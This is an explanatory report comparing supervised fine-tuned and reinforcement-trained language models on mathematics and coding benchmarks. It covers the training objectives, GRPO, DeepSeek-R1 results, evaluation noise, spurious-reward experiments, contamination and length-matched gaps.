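# The measured gap between supervised fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained language models on reasoning tasks

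## Training by imitation and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the two main ways to train a language model further after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large text collection. Suppose two models share the same pretraining. One then learns through supervised fine-tuning to copy worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The other is trained by reinforcement learning: it attempts such problems itself and receives a reward whenever an attempt ends in a correct answer. This report is about how far apart the two models score on problems that neither has seen.

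The size of the gap bears on whether systems that only imitate can compete with systems trained on outcomes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that this is unlikely in the longer term, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a much larger danger. If that is right, a small gap would be good news.

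### Copying answers token by token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more probable. The resulting base model continues text in the manner of its training data. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining does not train the model to follow a user's instructions.

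Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same rule and changes the text. The training set now consists of pairs, a problem x and a worked answer y, and training maximises the average log-likelihood of the answers:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{j,t}\mid x_j,\,y_{j,<t}\big)$$

The outer sum runs over the M pairs in the training set, and the inner sum runs over the T_j tokens of the jth worked answer. θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the problem and the tokens before it. A token contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and −0.11 if the model gives it 0.9. The maximum is zero, which would mean the model reproduces every worked answer with certainty.

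The formula does not measure whether the answer is right. It weights every token equally, so the key step in a solution counts as much as the word "therefore", and a wrong solution in the training set influences the model as much as a correct one. The quality has to come from whoever wrote the examples. This is the basis for the argument that imitation limits how capable a model can become. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to generalise beyond the capability of the humans it imitates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* allows one exception, that an imitator can outperform its source by acting faster and smoothing out the source's inconsistencies.

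The argument also applies when the source is not human. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, is also SFT, and the ceiling, if there is one, is then the source model's ability.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers that the model itself has written. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which sets out an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu 3 recipe puts a verification function in its place: a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, say, or checks whether a response obeys an explicit instruction. In the simplest case the reward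 r is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training then maximises the expected reward, minus a penalty:

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, first over the problems in the training set 𝒟 and then over the answers that the model writes to each. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the model at the start of the stage. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and may be zero. In the best-documented large RLVR run, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every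 400 steps, so the penalty restrained the model only weakly.

Without the penalty, and with rewards of 0 and 1, the objective is the probability that a single answer is correct, averaged over the training problems. This is pass@1, the score that model comparisons commonly report. RLVR therefore trains directly on the quantity that the tests measure, while SFT trains on a proxy for it. This alone is reason to expect RLVR to have some advantage on pass@1, but the result could differ on pass@k, which allows several attempts.

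To estimate pass@1, testers let the model answer each problem n times and take the share of correct answers:

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

where p_i is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise; the score for a whole test is the average over its problems. DeepSeek used between 4 and 64 answers per problem, depending on the size of the test. Its researchers sampled with some randomness, because always taking the most probable token made models with long answers repeat themselves and made scores jump between versions of the same model.

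RLVR needs problems with checkable answers. The check usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, and its accuracy reward did not constrain the reasoning.

SFT and RLVR are more similar than their formulas suggest. Wang and colleagues write both as one kind of update, which changes the log-probability of each token in some text in proportion to a weight. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed set of examples and the weight is always 1. In RLVR, the current model generates the text, and the weight is typically positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. Rejection sampling lies in between. The model generates many answers, a check discards the wrong ones, and the model then trains on the rest as in SFT, so correct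 answers get a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. RLVR therefore differs from SFT both in where the text comes from and in whether training penalizes wrong answers. An experiment that compares RLVR only with SFT on other people's solutions does not separate the effects of these two differences.

### Group relative policy optimization, with an example

An algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's weights. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from an unfinished answer what reward the finished one will get. DeepSeek's researchers considered this prediction especially doubtful for long reasoning, because the model may later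 revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares the model's answers with one another.

The algorithm takes one problem and samples a group of answers from the current model. DeepSeek used groups of 16; a group of 8 is enough to show the arithmetic. Say that 2 of the 8 answers are correct. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of this kind the standard deviation depends only on the mean, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives, and here it is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

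$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. Apart from rounding, the advantages of the two correct and six wrong answers sum to zero. Every token in an answer is weighted by that answer's advantage, whether the step it belongs to is good or bad. The update then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the model. Once the ratio between a token's new and old probability passes a set bound in the intended direction, further movement brings no gain. The updated model then generates new groups of answers, and the process repeats. In DeepSeek's run, each step covered 32 problems with 16 answers each, or 512 answers.

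A correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare. If 1 answer in 8 is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division.

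If all 8 answers are wrong, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions the small constant that keeps the fraction defined. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens when all 8 answers are correct. *DAPO* (2025) reports that all-correct groups become more common as training goes on, so fewer problems in each batch contribute. Its remedy is to sample extra problems and discard groups that are all correct or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the discarded share rises and then levels off, because some problems still get both correct and wrong answers.

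On a hard problem, a model usually has to generate many answers to produce at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. That is about 10 answers at a success rate of 10 percent and about 100 at 1 percent. At a rate of zero, no amount of sampling produces a success.

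So RLVR gets its signal from problems that the model already solves sometimes. This supports the view that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely, but does not prove it. Practice on these problems could raise the success rate on others above zero, and those would then provide a signal too. SFT can use problems that the model would never solve by itself, because a worked answer supplies a target for every token. Hybrid Post-Training, a method that Wang and colleagues describe, uses this difference. It applies reinforcement learning to a problem if the share of correct answers in the group is above a threshold, and SFT on a worked answer if it is not.

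### How real pipelines mix the stages

DeepSeek did once train a model by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its developers skipped SFT on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. After 10,400 steps of GRPO it solved competition mathematics far better than at the start, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model that DeepSeek built to fix these faults, DeepSeek-R1, came out of a sequence of four stages:

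1. SFT of the base model on a few thousand long reasoning examples. R1-Zero wrote the raw material, filters kept the correct and readable answers, another DeepSeek model rewrote them, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. Rejection sampling and SFT. The stage 2 model generated answers to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation.
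4. A final round of reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

According to the training settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, both rounds of SFT start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, although Wang and colleagues describe stage 3 as continuing from the stage 2 model. If so, the reinforcement learning in stage 2 affected the finished model only through text that it was trained to imitate.

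Other developers combine the two methods differently. The open model OLMo 2 was trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises as SFT, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer), then RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* notes that some developers mix a small share of SFT updates into the reinforcement learning stage to keep it stable. The models on the imitation side of a comparison have seldom been trained by imitation alone. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary instruction-tuned model against which DeepSeek compares R1, had already been through both SFT and reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, even describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents held close to a predictive base model. "SFT model" and "RL model" are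 therefore labels for the last or the dominant stage of training, so an experiment that isolates one stage is more informative here than a comparison of two finished models.

### The tests, and what a comparison can hold fixed

Six tests recur in the experiments:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number.
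- MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, most of them easier than AIME.
- GPQA Diamond asks questions at doctoral level in physics, chemistry and biology.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems by date, so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data.
- Codeforces is a website for programming contests, and testers convert a model's results there into the rating that a human contestant would get.
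- SWE-bench Verified asks for repairs to real software repositories, and hidden tests decide whether a repair works.

A gap on any of these tests depends on what the experimenters kept equal. They could hold fixed:

- the base model. Even this is no guarantee of a start free of imitated reasoning, since the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.
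- the number of attempts at each test problem.
- the length of the answers. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and a longer answer means more computation per problem.
- the source of the imitated reasoning, which may be people, the model itself or a stronger model.
- the training problems. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning drew on 26,000 mathematics problems, while the SFT set of stage 3 held about 395,000 mathematics samples.
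- the training budget. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours and the creation of R1's SFT data about 5,000, a figure that leaves out the cost of training the models that wrote the data.

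## The gap on a single attempt at mathematics and coding problems

For a single attempt, the gap is the difference between two pass@1 scores:

$$\Delta=\text{pass@1}(\text{model trained with RLVR})-\text{pass@1}(\text{comparison model})$$

Both models should share the same pretraining. The reinforcement-trained model can be compared with the base model or with the developer's instruction-tuned version of it, and the size of the gap depends heavily on this choice.

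The best-documented case is three models that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3 is instruction-tuned, R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and R1 was trained in four stages. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* and are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating. Aider-Polyglot tests how well a model writes and edits code in several programming languages.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | R1-Zero minus V3 | R1 minus V3 |
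|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | +38.7 | +40.6 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | +5.7 | +7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | +13.8 | +29.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | +310 | +895 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | +16.7 | +12.4 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | −37.4 | +3.7 |

Percentage points understate the gap on an easy test. V3 fails 9.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems and R1-Zero fails 4.1 percent, so a gain of 5.7 points means 58 percent fewer errors. On AIME 2024, a gain of 38.7 points means 64 percent fewer errors. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Zero makes only 22 percent fewer errors than V3. By this measure, reinforcement learning alone gave a large advantage in competition mathematics and a modest one in programming. R1 makes 47 percent fewer errors than V3 on LiveCodeBench, but this reduction cannot be attributed to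 reinforcement learning alone because R1's SFT data included about 211,000 coding samples.

Most of the gain comes from hard problems. On the easiest three of the five levels in the MATH collection, R1-Zero reached 90 to 95 percent early in training and stayed there, while its score on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent. The coding results are similar. R1-Zero solves 98 percent of the easy LiveCodeBench problems and R1 solves all of them, but on the hard ones they score 17 and 34 percent. A test of only easy problems would show almost no difference between the two models.

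The result reverses on Aider-Polyglot, where R1-Zero scores 37 points below V3. DeepSeek's testers required answers in a "diff" format, which lists changes to a file instead of the whole file. R1-Zero scored 46.6 percent on IFEval, a test of following explicit format instructions, against 86.1 percent for V3. R1-Zero probably scored lower on Aider-Polyglot because it often failed to deliver its code in the required format, although DeepSeek did not test this separately. DeepSeek's researchers credit part of the later recovery to the non-reasoning and software engineering examples they added to the SFT data, which taught something that a reward for correct answers had not.

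R1-Zero does at least as well as R1 where the format matters less. It leads by 4 points on GPQA Diamond and by 9 points on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, where V3 scores 43.2, R1-Zero 88.1 and R1 78.8.

### Measured from the base model or from the instruction-tuned model

R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems at the start of its training, so its gap over the base model is 62.3 points, compared with 38.7 over V3. Papers on reinforcement learning often report the gap over the base model because it shows what the training run changed. That figure does not show how much reinforcement learning improves on other methods, since ordinary post-training also raises a base model's score substantially, in this case by roughly 24 points.

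The base model's score is also harder to interpret. The prompt template requires a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags, so some of the early rise may come from learning that format. This affects the comparison with V3 less, because V3 had already learned to follow instructions.

But V3's own training included some reinforcement learning, so the 38.7 points are the gap between large-scale RLVR and the ordinary post-training of late 2024, not between RLVR and SFT alone. A model trained only by SFT might have scored lower. Any answers from an R1-type model in V3's SFT data would also narrow the measured gap, because V3 would have learned by imitation part of what reinforcement learning had produced.

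The comparison that first drew attention to reasoning models has a weaker design. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and its obvious counterpart was GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model. DeepSeek's report lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1 side by side:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 79.2 | +69.9 |
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 96.4 | +21.8 |
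| LiveCodeBench | 32.9 | 63.4 | +30.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 759 | 2061 | +1302 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 75.7 | +25.8 |

DeepSeek took the o1 figures from official reports because its researchers had difficulty reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China. It does not give the architecture or size of GPT-4o or o1, so it is unclear whether they share a base model. The 69.9-point gap between them on AIME is 29 points wider than the gap between V3 and R1, even though o1 and R1 score almost the same. Nearly all of the difference comes from GPT-4o, which was much weaker than V3 at competition mathematics. The size of a gap can therefore depend more on the comparison model than on reinforcement learning.

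### Smaller models with a shared base

Many research groups tried in 2025 to repeat the R1-Zero experiment on smaller open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but they used different prompts, answer lengths and numbers of runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested the resulting models with one evaluation program on one type of machine. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

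Two of the base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, have 7 billion parameters each, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had additional pretraining on mathematics. The table shows the base models, Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions, and four models that other groups trained from the same bases with reinforcement learning. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

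| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 | 30.1 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 38.7 ± 1.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (from Qwen2.5-7B) | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 | 77.9 ± 0.8 | 39.0 ± 0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero (from Qwen2.5-7B) | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 47.6 ± 1.7 |
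| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 29.0 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 41.3 ± 0.9 |
| LIMR (from Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 | 39.3 ± 0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (from Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 43.8 ± 1.1 |

Four reinforcement learning runs scored 12 to 19 points higher on MATH-500 than the base model. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, the same runs scored between 6 points lower and 7 points higher. SimpleRL-Zoo matches Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on most of the tests, and only Open Reasoner Zero is clearly ahead of its instruction-tuned counterpart.

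Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning remains superior to reinforcement learning, with Open Reasoner Zero as the one exception, but their results are more mixed. LIMR and Oat-Zero beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points on AIME 2024, and Oat-Zero also beats it on OlympiadBench. The paper describes Open Reasoner Zero as ahead on every benchmark, but it scores 3 points lower than the instruction-tuned model on the Minerva mathematics test. Instruction tuning also often includes some reinforcement learning, so these results do not show that imitation alone works better. They show that a modest RLVR run on a small model can fail to match a company's ordinary post-training, whereas DeepSeek found a large gap.

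### Chance on a test of 30 problems

AIME has 30 problems a year, in two papers of 15. If a model answers each of N problems once and its true success rate is p, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With p = 0.5 and N = 30, the standard error is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points. A model whose true accuracy is 50 percent will score below 41 or above 59 percent in about a third of such tests. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13 points if their errors are independent.

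Sampling many answers per problem reduces only part of this error. Write p_i for the probability that the model solves problem i, and n for the number of answers to each problem. If the 30 problems are a random draw from all the problems that the examiners might have set, the variance of the score is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{n}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right]$$

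The first term reflects luck in the choice of problems and the second reflects luck in the answers. Only the second shrinks as n grows. If a model has an even chance of solving every problem, drawing 64 answers per problem, as DeepSeek did on AIME, cuts the standard error from 9.1 points to 1.1. If it always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, the average is the same, but the error stays at 9.1 points however many answers the testers draw. Real models lie somewhere between these cases. Testing two models on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because an easier set usually raises both scores.

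Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much chance affects scores by running nine models 20 times each. Scores for the same model varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, most on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems. Many papers had reported a single run. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, changed scores by up to 15 points, and running a model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8. Two common evaluation programs both scored one model at 26.6 percent, but scored another at 22.2 and 17.7 percent. The paper recommends at least ten runs for tests the size of AIME and AMC.

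Some published gains disappeared under these conditions. Several groups had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs. For one resulting series, Open-RS, the reported gains were 10 to 15 points. In the retest, its three versions scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 percent for the starting model.

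DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, did improve on it, scoring 37.0 on AIME 2024 and 30.3 on AIME 2025, 8 points higher on each. The two models' standard deviations on AIME 2024 were 6.6 and 4.8 points over ten runs each, so the standard error of the difference is √((6.6² + 4.8²)/10) ≈ 2.6 points, about a third of the gain. One of the paper's charts makes the gains look weaker because it compares average scores with the spread of single runs. A difference between two averages can be real even if it lies inside that spread.

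### Weak starting scores

A gain can also appear because the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with the official figures for the same Qwen models and with the standardised retest. In most of the papers the starting score was significantly too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. The causes they list include wrong prompt formats, poor extraction of the final answer, unsuitable sampling temperatures and limits on answer length. These problems can be fixed without changing the model's weights, so a training run that only compensates for them has added little.

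*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reported that training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4 percent to 78.5, a gain of 29.1 points. Hochlehnert's group retested the untrained model and measured 64.3 percent. From that baseline, the gain would be 14 points, about half of what the paper reported. The comparison is rough, because better settings might also have raised the trained model's score. But LIMR and Oat-Zero, which were trained from the same base model, gained 12 and 15 points when the retest measured scores before and after training in the same way.

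Changing only the prompt can change Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score almost as much as training does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the spurious-reward experiment by the same team, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over the default Qwen prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, by contrast, score best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat template and lose points without one. Giving the base model and the instruction-tuned model identical prompts can therefore put either at a disadvantage.

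### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues tested how much of the gain depends on the reward being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the same data each time and changed only the reward rule. One rule rewarded answers at random, with probability one half. Another rewarded only answers that matched a label known to be wrong, and a third rewarded any answer placed in the box that marks a final result. A fourth, majority vote, treated the model's most common answer as correct.

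| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | +21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | +13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the full gain. In a revision of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping rule in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards would raise and lower each token's probability equally on average. Clipping upsets this balance for tokens that are already likely. If the rule stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper bound of 1.08, so the rule limits only decreases, at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 can reach both bounds, 0.06 and 0.04. Over many updates, clipping therefore makes the model do more of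 what it already tended to do.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that tendency is useful. The model often writes its reasoning as Python code, though it cannot run it. Before training, it did so in 65 percent of its answers, and these were correct 60.9 percent of the time, against 28.0 percent for answers without code. After training with spurious rewards, the share rose above 90 percent. If the two success rates had stayed the same, a share of 90 percent would have given a score of 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6, about 8 points above the starting score. The remaining 13 points of the random-reward gain must come from other changes, possibly including better compliance with the test's format.

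The effect is largely confined to Qwen. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious ones. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a related contrast in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* when they deliberately corrupted training labels. Llama's progress in mathematics suffered once half or more of the labels were wrong. Qwen models did well in mathematics even with poor rewards, but lost that robustness on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. They attribute the difference between the models to pretraining. They also found that training on only eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.0 points. Almost any training seems to bring out mathematical behaviour that this model already had.

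These experiments support the view that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely, at least for this family of models and at this scale of training. Correct rewards still helped more than random ones on AIME 2024, raising the score by 15.3 points compared with 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, Shao and colleagues report a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rules changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The content of the reward seems to matter more when the problems are less familiar.

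### Contamination, and problems newer than the models

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, could explain both the Qwen results and the contrast between the two years of AIME, since a model that has seen a solution may need only a little more training to reproduce it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also searches the model for the layers through which training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers. It treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This criterion is weak because it also includes problems that the model actually learned to solve.

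Other evidence suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training data that, as far as its researchers can tell, did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training sources. In their account, clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This effect does not require leaked problems in the reinforcement learning data, but it does not rule out leaked test problems in pretraining.

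To reduce contamination, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word pieces with a test question or reference solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its mathematical training problems for SFT and reinforcement learning from competitions before 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* states that this method misses paraphrases and that tests released before 2024 may be contaminated. MATH-500 is one of these older tests. Since V3 and R1 share a base model, test problems leaked into the pretraining data would raise both scores, and would widen the gap only if reinforcement learning were better at drawing out memorised solutions.

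Testing on problems written after training avoids the risk that a model has memorised them. In DeepSeek's AIME 2025 test, V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems (22 percent) and R1 solved 11.3 (75 percent). The gap is 53 percentage points, wider than the 41 on AIME 2024, because V3's score fell much further than R1's. If memorisation had caused the earlier gap, it should have narrowed on the new problems. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points even if each model had answered only once and faced a different set of problems. On the 2024 AMC 12, an easier competition that also postdates the base model's training data, V3 scored 98.3 points out of 150 and R1 scored 143.7.

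On AIME 2024, the gap between V3 and R1-Zero is 38.7 points, and the same calculation gives a standard error of about 12 points. On MATH-500, the gap is 5.7 points and the standard error is 1.6. Both gaps are larger than chance would produce, although contamination remains possible on MATH-500. The 1.9-point difference between R1-Zero and R1 on AIME 2024 could easily be due to chance.

None of the random-reward experiments used DeepSeek-V3-Base, so some of R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 percent may come from effects unrelated to correct rewards. Such effects are less likely to explain the gap between R1-Zero and V3, because V3 had already learned to answer in the expected format, and a better prompt would have to double its AIME 2024 score to close the gap.

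Gains among the 7-billion-parameter models differ more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. LIMR gained 10 points over its base on AIME 2024 but lost 1 on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero's gain fell from 7 points to zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting to the older test, although the low scores on AIME 2025 could also simply mean that the newer problems were too hard for models of this size. Open Reasoner Zero gained 16 points over its base on both tests and beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 7 points on AIME 2024 and 8 on AIME 2025. It is the only one of the four that still beats both its base and the instruction-tuned model on AIME 2025.

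The coding gap has had less scrutiny because the retests and random-reward experiments covered only mathematics, but contamination is less of a concern. The LiveCodeBench problems in DeepSeek's test date from August 2024 to January 2025, after the base model's training data cutoff of July 2024, so solutions memorised in pretraining are unlikely to explain R1-Zero's 14-point lead over V3 or R1's 30-point lead over V3. DeepSeek used 8 answers per problem, and nobody has yet published independent, repeated coding tests of these models like those for the small mathematics models.

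## The gap at equal answer length

A reasoning model usually writes far more than an instruction-tuned model before it answers, so part of its lead on a single attempt comes from the extra computation it uses to answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results for R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8 percent of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, about twelve times the 711 tokens that GPT-4o used to solve 24.7 percent.

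The length-matched gap removes this advantage. Write S_R(n) for the score of the reinforcement-trained model when its answers average n tokens, and S_C for the score of the comparison model, whose answers average n_C tokens. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{length}}=S_R(n_C)-S_C$$

If the reinforcement-trained model normally writes n_R tokens, the ordinary gap is the length-matched gap plus whatever the model gains by writing more:

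$$S_R(n_R)-S_C=\Delta_{\text{length}}+\big[S_R(n_R)-S_R(n_C)\big]$$

The reasoning model's score at the comparison model's answer length, S_R(n_C), usually has to be estimated, because reasoning models seldom write answers that short.

### Ord's decomposition

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) made such an estimate for Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Users can run the model without extended thinking or give it a budget of thinking tokens, so the same weights can be scored at several answer lengths. Ord compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had trained further to produce Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He used scores and token counts from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

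For MATH level 5, the hardest level of the MATH collection, Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of output tokens, and the points lay close to a straight line. He then extended the line down to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The length-matched gap is the 6 percentage points between the line and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score at that length. The line rises another 28 points as the answers become 30 times as long. The whole gap is therefore 34 points, and longer answers account for 28 of them, or 82 percent.

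The line rises 28 points over a 30-fold increase in length, or 28/log₂(30) ≈ 5.7 points per doubling. The newer model's advantage at a fixed length is therefore about as large as the gain from doubling the length.

Ord repeated the calculation on GPQA Diamond and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of AIME:

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
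|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

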